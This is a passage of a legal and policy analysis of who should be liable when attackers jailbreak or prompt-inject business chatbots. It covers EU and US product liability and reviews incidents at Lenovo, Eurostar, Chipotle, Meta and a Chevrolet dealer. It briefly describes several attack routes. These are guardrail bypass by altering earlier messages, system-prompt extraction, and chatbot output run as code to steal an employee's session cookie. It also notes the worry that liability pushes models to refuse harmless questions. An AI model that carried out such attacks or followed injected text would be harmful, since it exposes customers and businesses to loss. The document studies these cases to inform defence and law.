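The game has no attacker and treats safety as a single number, so 0.2 of the developer's training is as good as 0.2 of the retailer's filtering. This is in tension with the argument that each company holds a precaution the others lack. In the game, the developer can withdraw because the retailer can do the same work, although at a higher cost. If only the developer can repair a weakness, the retailer can't make up for the developer's withdrawal, and an attacker will look for that weakness. The game therefore gives a separate reason for binding both companies, one that applies even when their precautions are interchangeable.

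Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can't make the product less safe than it was when it arrived, so their analysis leaves out damage the vendor may have done by accident. In a footnote to the June 2025 version, they acknowledge that fine-tuning can weaken safety but leave the problem for later work. A safety floor on the finished product would catch such damage if someone tested for it, while a floor on the original model would not.

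The game also has no courts, no victims seeking compensation and no bankruptcies. Companies in it know exactly what the rule requires and whether they have complied, whereas real retailers and regulators can't measure a chatbot's safety that precisely. Companies that are unsure whether they meet a standard may do extra work to be safe, or may gamble that nobody will check. A company with little money may also ignore a large potential loss because it couldn't pay for it.

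Competition could change the results in either direction. The main analysis has one developer and one specialist, but the retailer's vendor can choose among several models. A developer that cuts back on safety will lose customers if vendors can tell which models are safer, but may lose nothing if they can't. Laufer and colleagues list competition among specialists and among developers as open questions, along with other payment arrangements, such as a fixed price. Payment arrangements matter because a business that buys API access usually pays for the amount of text processed rather than sharing its profits. A developer that publishes its weights for free may receive no revenue from the retailer. In the game, it would then invest nothing in safety without a floor, although real developers may also care about their reputation.

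Finally, the game assumes that a safer product earns more, which carmakers used to doubt. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in its 1956 safety campaign but gained no competitive edge, and the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell" (Arbel 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). If customers won't pay extra for a chatbot that resists jailbreaks, neither company in the game invests in safety without a rule. A weak floor then can't reduce voluntary investment in safety, because there is none, but the developer would still leave as much of the work as possible to the specialist.

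### From minimum standards to liability

A floor sets the standard a company must meet before anyone is hurt, while liability makes it pay for harm afterwards. Laufer and colleagues warn that their work shouldn't guide the choice between product liability and other tools such as taxes.

Suppose the regulator sets no safety floor, but the specialist alone has to compensate anyone the product harms. In the example with equal revenue shares, suppose also that each extra 0.1 of safety saves the specialist 0.02 in expected compensation. The specialist then adds 0.35 of safety instead of 0.25. The developer still adds 0.25, because if it cut back, the specialist would not make up the difference and the product would earn less. Total safety rises from 0.50 to 0.60, as long as the specialist can still make a profit.

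Making only the retailer liable needn't backfire the way a weak safety floor does. A floor guarantees the developer a certain level of final safety whatever it does itself, and ordinary compensation does not. But if extra precautions save the retailer much more when the model is bad than when it is good, the retailer will replace some of the safety the developer withdraws, and part of the problem returns. Even if the retailer doesn't do this, the developer ignores the harm to the burned customer when it decides how much to invest.

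Negligence can work more like a minimum safety standard, depending on the test the court applies. If the retailer escapes liability whenever its finished chatbot is reasonably safe, a developer may rely on the retailer to make it so. The developer can rely on this less if the test is only whether the retailer's own precautions were reasonable, because the retailer may not have to make up for a worse model. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the test is the safety of the finished product, but victims can also claim against the maker of a defective component, which avoids much of the danger that developers will leave safety to retailers.

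The backfiring result is therefore a good argument against weak product standards that bind only retailers or vendors, but it is weaker evidence against making retailers liable for compensation. The earlier burns example is a stronger argument against that liability, because both precautions were worth their cost and a single liable company had a reason to take only its own.

### The argument for one liable party

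A victim may be better off with one company to sue, because finding out which of several companies failed could take experts and years of litigation, and each company would have a reason to blame the others. A company that knows it alone is liable can also estimate its risk, buy insurance and start preventing harm without waiting for a court to define everyone's duties. Calabresi also counted the cost of running the legal system among the costs of accidents, and that cost is higher when three companies each need lawyers.

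In much of Europe, the Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and requires the operator to carry insurance or other financial security. Victims normally can't sue suppliers, so they don't need to investigate the whole supply chain.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* applies similar reasoning to whoever runs a model. But commenters on the post predict that individuals would set up limited companies just to hold the liability, and that businesses would use shell companies for the same purpose. When only one party can be liable, its owners can gain a lot by making sure it has no money. The nuclear system deals with this by making financial security compulsory, but few countries would want to demand that of every small business with a chatbot.

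A rule based on who runs the model could also affect purchasing more than safety. Another commenter suggests that a business might pay for a hosted model to avoid the risk of running a downloaded one itself, and it would have reason to do so even if the downloaded model were equally safe. The discussion also includes an exception to the single-party principle. When someone asks whether Anthropic should be liable for what a user does with its Claude model, the reply is that both Anthropic and the user should be, in different ways, if the user asks for a crime and the model commits it.

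Laufer's article argues that debates about which single actor can best prevent harm "miss the point", because a rule for one company changes what the others do. This argument goes too far for the false refunds, which the retailer can largely prevent alone, but is much more convincing for the burn.

Binding every company also needn't make it harder for the customer to recover her losses, since joint and several liability lets her collect the full amount from the retailer. The companies will then argue over how to split the damages, using contracts and test records that she lacks. That dispute will cost them money, but each company keeps a reason to take its own precautions, especially if courts divide the damages according to what each one failed to do.

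Vague duties would waste much of this advantage. If the law merely required all three companies to keep the chatbot safe, each could assume that another was testing the answers about gas. Each company's duties have to match what it controls. Some software security codes already divide duties by role in this way.

For small losses, holding one company liable may still be the better rule. If an attacker steals a single €80 refund, finding out which of three companies could have stopped it will cost more than €80, so the retailer might as well bear the loss and lower its refund limit.

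## Whether a jailbreak is a product defect or the attacker's wrong

The rules discussed so far divide the loss among companies that didn't want anyone to get hurt, whereas the attacker either wanted it or didn't care. When a burglar cuts through a shop's padlock, people blame the burglar, and few ask whether the lock-maker could have used thicker steel. If a jailbreak is treated the same way, the attacker owes the retailer for the stolen refunds and the customer for her burns. The companies owe nothing, because they built safeguards that someone deliberately broke.

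Nobody seriously disputes that the attacker is liable, but people disagree about whether the attacker's wrong excuses the companies. Those who would excuse the companies worry about the honest users of a general-purpose tool. If a developer has to pay for everything people trick its model into doing, it will probably make the model refuse far more questions, and most of the people turned away will be customers with harmless questions, such as how to light a heater.

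### A safe harbour for developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it for a customer's misuse of electricity. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster can't sue the phone company. Companies are usually liable only for harm they could reasonably foresee. Ball argues that this limit doesn't work for a technology that can help with almost anything people do by thinking, because nearly every misuse is foreseeable and the developer would be liable for nearly all of them.

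Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. The AI agent Manus came from a Chinese start-up and ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had caused harm, Ball thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. Lawsuits are an expensive way to help victims, who receive roughly half of what American defendants pay out. The federal programme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85 per cent to victims. Developers of open-weight models would also always look careless next to companies that keep their weights private, because private models can always have stronger safeguards.

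The proposal is a safe harbour, which is a rule that protects a company from certain claims as long as it meets set conditions. It would work like this:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies, which set technical standards for safety and security.
- A developer that chooses to join has to meet one body's standards and pass a yearly audit.
- In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability, over other people's misuse of its model.
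- The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- If the commission withdraws a lax body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection.

Ball doesn't want to leave everything to the police. Ball thinks that if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds a day, it would be unjust for taxpayers to pay for the whole response while the developer did nothing. Ball also lists resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility.

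The telephone comparison is weaker for a jailbroken chatbot than for ordinary misuse, because a phone line carries the fraudster's words unchanged, while the model writes the dangerous heater directions itself. The person who reads them may also be an innocent customer.

The safe harbour would also shift the loss away from developers without compensating the victim. Ball thinks tort law works reasonably well for companies that deploy AI, so the burned customer would have to rely on her claim against the retailer, which is weak if the retailer took sensible precautions. The proposal's main terms include no fund for people like her. Ball also suggests a milder version, in which a court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care but lets the claimant prove otherwise. That seems better, because a careful developer would keep most of the protection and a victim of a careless one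 could still win.

### Going after the attackers

Companies can sometimes find the people who abuse their models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed its safeguards and sold access to others. Microsoft said the buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

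Microsoft has its own investigators and mainly wanted to stop the group. The burned customer needs money, and she will probably never learn the attacker's name. Suppose victims identify one attacker in 20, and those attackers can pay for a tenth of the harm on average. A victim with a €90,000 injury would then recover an average of €450.

Criminal law could deter some attackers even if they have no money. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes new offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, while keeping developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. The law can punish the attacker and also make a company pay the victim, just as a court can jail an arsonist and still hold a landlord liable for locked fire exits.

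### Defects and crimes in American law

In the United States, a claimant normally has to prove a design defect under one of two tests, depending on the state. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the product's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Many courts also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

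For the burn, the alternative might be a filter on answers about gas, or safety training that other developers already used. The court would consider how much less useful it made the chatbot. A filter that stopped 95 per cent of dangerous answers but also blocked a third of ordinary questions about heaters might not count as reasonable. If it blocked only one of those questions in 500, it probably would. The customer would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, a point the judge in the Garcia case accepted at an early stage.

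A maker usually can't defend itself just by showing that someone misused its product, because courts expect designs to account for foreseeable misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker had to take reasonable care to protect people in collisions. Cars aren't intended for collisions, but collisions are common enough to be foreseeable. Developers pay people to attempt jailbreaks before releasing a model, so they can hardly claim that jailbreaks are unforeseeable.

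Claimants have a harder case when a crime caused the harm, because a court may decide that the crime was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between a company's mistake and the harm. In *Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003), a tyre failed at night in Nebraska, and a man who found the stranded driver murdered her. The state's supreme court held that Ford and the tyre maker, Firestone, were not liable, because they might have foreseen that the tyre would fail but had no duty to anticipate a murder.

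In 2003 Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss claims that Boeing had made its cockpit doors too weak to keep out the hijackers of 11 September 2001. A cockpit door is meant partly to keep intruders out, whereas tyres aren't meant to protect drivers from murderers. American courts generally don't excuse a defendant because someone else committed a crime if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

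A jailbreak is much more like the hijacking than the murder, because developers build safeguards to stop people from getting harmful output. A defendant therefore can't escape liability just because a criminal intervened, but the customer still has to prove that the design was defective or that someone was careless. Hellerstein's ruling let the claims against Boeing continue but did not decide whether Boeing was liable.

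Legislators can choose a different rule. A 2005 federal law protects American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. It has an exception for defective designs, but if someone commits a crime by deliberately firing the gun, the law treats that act as the sole legal cause of the injury. This is the attacker-only view, and gun makers didn't have to accept any new oversight in return, whereas developers would under Ball's proposal.

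### Users who jailbreak and people who didn't

Suppose a man asks the retailer's chatbot how to alter a patio heater to burn hotter. The chatbot refuses and explains the danger. He gets past its safeguards, follows its directions and starts a fire that burns him and his neighbour.

His own claim is weak, because he knew about the danger and worked to get around a safeguard that protected him. Most American states would reduce his compensation by his share of the blame, and many would give him nothing if that share was more than half. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, his fault may reduce or eliminate his claim. If he lost €90,000 and a court put 80 per cent of the blame on him, he would receive at most €18,000.

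The neighbour did nothing wrong. American courts have generally let bystanders sue the makers of defective products, and the directive gives rights to anyone the product injures, whether or not they bought or used it. In the neighbour's claim, the man is a third party, so under the directive his share of the fault doesn't reduce what the neighbour can claim from a company whose chatbot was defective. The company can therefore owe the neighbour the full amount even if it owes the man very little.

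The burned customer in the original example was using the chatbot, but she is in the same position as the neighbour because she asked an ordinary question and the attacker had planted the harmful text.

Children and people in crisis don't fit the description of a user who knowingly takes a risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI partly blamed his misuse of the chatbot and cited its terms, which forbid users from bypassing its protections. A company that knows many of its users are teenagers can foresee that some of them will try to get past a refusal. Under the directive's explanatory recitals, manufacturers should allow for the foreseeable behaviour of children.

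### Chatbots and models as products in the EU

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software however it is supplied, including software that runs on a supplier's servers. It also covers free products if a company supplies them as part of its business. Both the chatbot and the model can therefore be products under the directive.

The retailer counts as a manufacturer if it developed the chatbot, had someone else develop it, or put its own name on it. If it passed on the vendor's chatbot under the vendor's name, it might be only a distributor. A distributor is normally liable only if the victim asks who is responsible and it fails within a month to name a manufacturer, another responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) describes a stricter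 Danish bill that would make distributors prove they weren't at fault.

The developer is liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective. It has a defence if it proves that the cause was the chatbot's design or the instructions the chatbot's manufacturer gave the developer. So if the model was sound and the retailer's design made the chatbot unsafe, the claim against the developer should fail. A vendor that substantially modified the model can also be liable as a manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

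Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside any commercial activity. If the vendor built its product on a university's free model, the customer could sue the vendor, but not the university, for a defect in the model.

The biggest uncertainty about the burn is whether the directive covers bad advice. A recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in print doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction.

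The retailer would say that its chatbot, as in *Krone*, gave bad advice about something else, a heater. The customer could reply that the software produced the directions when she typed her question, and that nobody had written them in advance. According to the new directive's recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution" and people expect its design to prevent hazardous behaviour. Her argument seems better, because her complaint is about how the program behaved after an attack, but the court hasn't decided the point. The *Krone* ruling applied the old directive, which didn't mention software.

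### What makes a product defective

Article 7 tests a product against the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires, so it doesn't matter what this particular customer expected. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the company presented the product, and its instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of its intended users;
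- its ability to learn or gain new features after release;
- its interaction with other products;
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity;
- when the product left the manufacturer's control.

The recitals add that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for harm that behaviour causes. This helps the customer, because a developer can't escape liability just by saying that nobody expected the model's behaviour.

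An otherwise defective chatbot is still defective if a warning under the chat window says its answers may be wrong. But the warning can affect how people reasonably use the chatbot, for instance if it says to follow the printed manual when connecting a gas cylinder.

If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court also considers whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. This rule might cover a company that sells a separate filter for blocking dangerous answers, since the retailer bought the filter for that purpose.

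### Proving a claim

Without the companies' records, a customer would often be unable to prove that a language model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so the directive gives the customer some help.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the developer's test results. The AI Act doesn't give the retailer or the customer a clear right to see those results. The court has to protect trade secrets and can order only what is necessary and proportionate. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies that aren't defendants, so if she sues only the retailer, she may have to rely on national rules to get the developer's test results.

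The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose what it should, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and they limit foreseeable use to lawful and readily predictable behaviour. An attacker would therefore have trouble relying on the malfunction ground. The customer's question about lighting a heater is clearly foreseeable, and she could argue that directions likely to burn her were an obvious malfunction.

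If she proves a defect and injuries like hers typically result from such a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such difficulty, and she should not have to explain how the AI system works. The companies can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

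She normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which company could be liable. There is also an overall limit, usually ten years from when the product reached the market.

### The state-of-the-art defence

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. This is usually called the state-of-the-art or development risk defence.

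The development-risk defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it doesn't cover a known flaw just because nobody can fix it. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence after a mineral-water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack. The danger of such cracks was well known, even if the producer had no way of finding that particular one. A chatbot developer faces a similar problem, because everyone in the industry knows that people can jailbreak models. The developer might have a better chance if it could show that the attack used an entirely new kind of weakness, but a court could still treat the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks as the defect.

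A company also can't defend itself by showing that a defect appeared only after the product's release if the company still controlled the software, or the missing safety updates, that caused it. A developer that hosts its model can update it at any time. If researchers publish a serious jailbreak in March and the developer still hasn't protected the model in June, it can't defend itself by saying the model was safe when it launched in January. If the developer has published the weights, the vendor may be the one that failed to install the safer version.

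### When an attacker exploits the defect

Under Article 13 of the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The company that pays can still try to recover the money from the attacker under national law.

But this rule applies only once the claimant has established a defect. A successful attack doesn't always reveal one, because the recitals refer to a vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The company can't use the attacker's crime as a defence if its chatbot was defective, but it can argue that there was no defect because the chatbot resisted attacks as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

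### Which losses the directive covers

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not data leaks or purely financial loss. It also excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to any data used for work. Freeman and colleagues note that property claims no longer have a minimum amount. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

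In the retailer's case, this produces the following results:

| Loss | Under the directive | Other possible claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's burns | Covered if the chatbot was defective and the exclusion for information doesn't apply; includes medical costs and lost income | Negligence |
| Another customer's leaked address | The leak isn't covered by itself; an assault that results from it could be | Data protection law |
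| False refunds paid by the retailer | Not covered, because the retailer is a company and lost only money | Contracts with suppliers; a claim against the attacker |
| A customer's payment to the attacker's page | Not covered, because the customer lost only money | Consumer, contract or negligence law |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. This gap is large because an attacker who reaches a refund tool or a payment page usually wants money.

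### National laws and the December deadline

EU member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

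Germany's parliament scheduled its vote on a new product liability law for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the law passed that week. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

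A late national law matters because an Austrian customer can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. She would have to use the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and at least six other countries chose to keep the state-of-the-art defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out, so a developer could lose a case in Finland that it might have won in Germany. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts don't require a claimant's difficulties with proof to be "excessive". Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that change. Northern Ireland is the only part of the UK that has to adopt the new rules.

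The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but was later corrected). If the retailer launched its chatbot in October 2026, the old rules apply, and it is less certain that they treat software as a product. A substantial modification after the deadline would bring the chatbot under the new rules. Replacing the underlying model could count as one if the new model brought risks that the original assessment hadn't foreseen.

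### If no safeguard is fully reliable

Official assessments, including the *International AI Safety Report* and the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, agree that nobody can guarantee that a chatbot will resist every attack. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But some systems took much more effort to break than others. For questions about biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

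A claimant could use this evidence to argue that every chatbot is defective, because companies sell a product with a known flaw that can injure people. A company could use the same evidence to argue that none are, because the public can't be entitled to a level of safety that nobody can provide.

Neither argument fits the legal tests very well. A chatbot isn't defective merely because someone can jailbreak it, just as a lock isn't defective merely because someone can pick it. But if a known weakness could never be a defect, an industry could lower its legal duties by selling only weak products. A court could compare how long different systems take to jailbreak, such as ten minutes for one and seven hours for another.

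Suppose testers try the same 1,000 attacks on ten similar models, using questions about gas appliances. Nine of the models give dangerous directions between 5 and 20 times, and the tenth does so 400 times. Under the directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. But when nine ordinary competitors do at least 20 times better, it is hard to argue that the public should expect no more from the tenth. The American risk-utility test would probably lead to the same result, because the other nine show that safer designs were available.

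The harder case is a customer injured by one of the nine better models. The company could say that a failure rate of 1 per cent under deliberate attack is good. The customer could compare herself to the person with the exploding bottle, who doesn't have to prove that the factory's other bottles were bad. The cracked bottle differs from the rest of its batch, while every copy of a model has the same weakness, so the comparison is inexact. But the directive has one test for all defects, and even careful manufacturers must pay if their products aren't safe enough.

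It seems fairest to judge the customer's claim by her own use of the chatbot. She asked a shop how to light a heater, and people are entitled to expect that the answer won't burn them. It shouldn't matter much to her claim that an attacker first had to spend seven hours jailbreaking the chatbot. That effort matters more when the claimant is the attacker, because someone who spends seven hours defeating a safeguard can't reasonably expect it to protect him.

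This would make a company pay for some attacks that it could not have stopped at a reasonable cost. That is normal under strict liability, but negligence law gives careful companies more protection. If the developer had tested its model thoroughly and fixed known weaknesses quickly, the success of a seven-hour attack using a new method would be weak evidence of carelessness, and the customer could lose a negligence claim even if she would win under the directive.

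## Whose weakness the attackers used in recent incidents

The best-known attacks on business chatbots took much less effort than a seven-hour attack, and most worked because of ordinary mistakes in the software around the model. Whether a careful company should pay for the damage from an attack that long is still mostly a theoretical question.

The recent cases with the most public detail involve Lenovo, Eurostar, Chipotle and Meta. For each, it helps to know who supplied the model, what failed in the model, what failed in the product around it, who was harmed, who fixed the problem and who bore the cost.

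### Lenovo

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), the outlet's researchers got Lena to include computer code in an answer, and Lenovo's website ran the code instead of displaying it as text. When a support employee opened the conversation, the code could also run in the employee's browser and send out the session cookie that kept the employee logged in. An attacker with that cookie might have entered the support system as the employee and read other customers' chats.

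Programmers call this cross-site scripting, and the flaw is much older than chatbots. The usual remedy is to remove or disable any code in text before a website displays it.

The weakness that mattered was in Lenovo's product, whether Lenovo or a contractor had built that part. The chatbot's answer would have done no damage on a website that treated it as plain text. The researchers put part of the blame on "people-pleasing", the tendency of language models to go along with what users ask. But GPT-4 only wrote some web code, which many businesses pay models to do, and OpenAI could hardly have trained it never to write any.

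ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* dates the researchers' report to 22 July 2025. Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August. In a statement reproduced in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025), Lenovo thanked the researchers and said it had fixed the problem without putting customers at risk. Cybernews reported no thefts by anyone else, so the only known consequence was the repair work Lenovo had to do.

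### Eurostar

The train operator Eurostar had a similar flaw. According to Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in its website chatbot:

- The server checked only the newest message against its content rules, so a user could alter earlier messages and get past the safeguards.
- Once past them, Donald got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its model.
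- The website ran code that appeared in the chatbot's answers.
- The server accepted made-up identification numbers for conversations and messages.

Willing doesn't name the model or its supplier. Only the second weakness depended on how the model responded to an attack. The other three came from Eurostar's website and servers and would have existed with any model.

Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them in December 2025. A Eurostar spokesperson said in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. If so, an attacker with complete control of the chatbot could have stolen very little.

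In *eurostar chatbot analysis*, the software developer mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, argues that the whole affair was overblown. A vulnerability normally means that someone crossed a security boundary and caused demonstrable harm, mldangelo writes, and Donald had shown neither. mldangelo adds that getting past the filter of a public help chatbot only produces different text, and that some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. mldangelo considers the code in the answers a real bug, but a minor one, because Donald had run it only in his own browser, and notes that Donald also said the problems were not "desperately serious".

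mldangelo is right that nobody was hurt, but a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would also ask what could foreseeably have happened. In Lenovo's case, the same kind of bug became serious as soon as an employee opened the conversation.

Eurostar's handling of the security report could have hurt it more in court than the flaws themselves. Donald's team reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and got no reply. After a colleague complained through LinkedIn, Eurostar said it had no record of the report, because it had outsourced its reporting process in the meantime. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. If a criminal had used the flaws that July, Eurostar would have struggled to argue that it couldn't have known about them.

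### Chipotle and the one-dollar Chevrolet

In March 2026, posts circulated online showing Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot, answering programming questions. Chipotle doesn't appear to have said whether the posts were genuine, but CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that the company has since stopped such conversations.

According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, some developers then worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server, and one of them, Rob Dezendorf, connected Pepper to a coding program so that people could use the chatbot as a free programming assistant. Chipotle quickly changed the product to prevent this. Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. Gizmodo doesn't explain which language model, if any, Amelia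 used to write the code.

No customer was harmed, but Chipotle paid for the computing. CX Foundation thinks the company risked large bills, while Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor quoted by Gizmodo, thinks the use didn't meaningfully affect its costs. The cost depends on how many people use the chatbot this way. If an answer costs 2 cents, a programmer who asks 500 questions a day costs the company $10 a day, and 1,000 such programmers cost it $10,000 a day.

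Chipotle would also have trouble recovering the money from the people responsible. The lawyer Joseph DeMarco doubts that off-topic use of a free public chatbot counts as criminal hacking, and compares it to "taking too many free samples" at a supermarket. Lev-Aritz sees a possible claim for breach of the terms of use, but the damages would be hard to calculate. She thinks Dezendorf took a bigger legal risk by publishing instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots.

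In an older case, from December 2023, Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to produce a message agreeing to sell him a new car for $1, but he got nothing beyond the message. The dealership, in Watsonville, California, had bought the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, from Fullpath, a software vendor for car dealers. This is one of the few well-known cases with the same kind of supply chain as the retailer's.

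The model agreed to something it shouldn't have, but the chatbot had no power to sell a car, the dealership refused to honour the deal, and nobody lost any money. Bakke could hardly have relied on the promise the way the passenger in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* relied on an answer to an honest question.

### Meta and the Instagram accounts

Meta's case is the only one of the five with a large number of victims. Meta's AI support assistant helps people who are locked out of Instagram, partly by sending them links to reset their passwords. In spring 2026 attackers used it to get reset links for other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also took over short account names allegedly worth more than half a million dollars on resale.

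Meta reported to the Office of the Maine Attorney General that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, and that the company discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later (*Data Breach Notices*, 2026). The count is an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' real owners, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*.

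Accounts differ on whether the Meta incident was an attack on the model. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta writes that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check whether the e-mail address someone gave belonged to the account. Krebs on Security describes hackers tricking the chatbot, and quotes the researcher Ian Goldin, who thinks chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff.

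If Meta is right, this wasn't a jailbreak, because the model passed on a request it was meant to pass on. Meta has some reason to prefer this explanation, since it also wants people to trust its AI. In March it had advertised the same support system as able to "prevent an account takeover", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. Under either explanation, the software could have stopped the attack, whatever anyone typed to the chatbot, by comparing the new address with the one on file and rejecting a mismatch.

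Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the attack, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users verify their identity again. These users bore most of the harm. They lost control of their accounts, and strangers may have been able to read their private messages. Meta told Maine it was not offering the account holders identity theft protection.

The attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor login, which requires a code as well as a password. Meta would have a weak case for saying that victims who hadn't turned it on were partly at fault, because Meta had left the setting optional and the reset system was its own.

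Meta develops its own language models and appears to have supplied the one behind the assistant, so it has no outside developer to blame. It had the advantages people usually attribute to developers, such as access to the model and many engineers, but it missed a check that a small retailer could have asked for without knowing anything about AI.

### Comparing the five cases

| Incident | Model supplier | Failure in the model | Failure in the product | Who bore the harm or cost | Who acted | Would ordinary controls have been enough? |
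| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenovo, 2025 | OpenAI | Wrote code on request | Website ran the code | Lenovo, for repairs; no theft reported | Lenovo | Yes, safe handling of output |
| Eurostar, 2025 | Not named in the reports | Revealed its system prompt | Server trusted altered messages; website ran code | Eurostar, for repairs; no theft reported | Eurostar | Yes, except perhaps for the revealed prompt |
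| Chipotle, 2026 | IPsoft supplied the chatbot system; underlying model unclear | Answered programming questions | Outside programs could use the chatbot | Chipotle, for computing | Chipotle | Partly, through limits on access and use |
| Meta, 2026 | Apparently Meta | Disputed | No check that the e-mail address matched the account | Up to 20,225 account holders | Meta | Yes, an identity check |
| Chevrolet dealership, 2023 | OpenAI, through Fullpath | Produced a promise to sell for $1 | None that led to a loss | Nobody lost money | The dealership refused the sale | They were enough |

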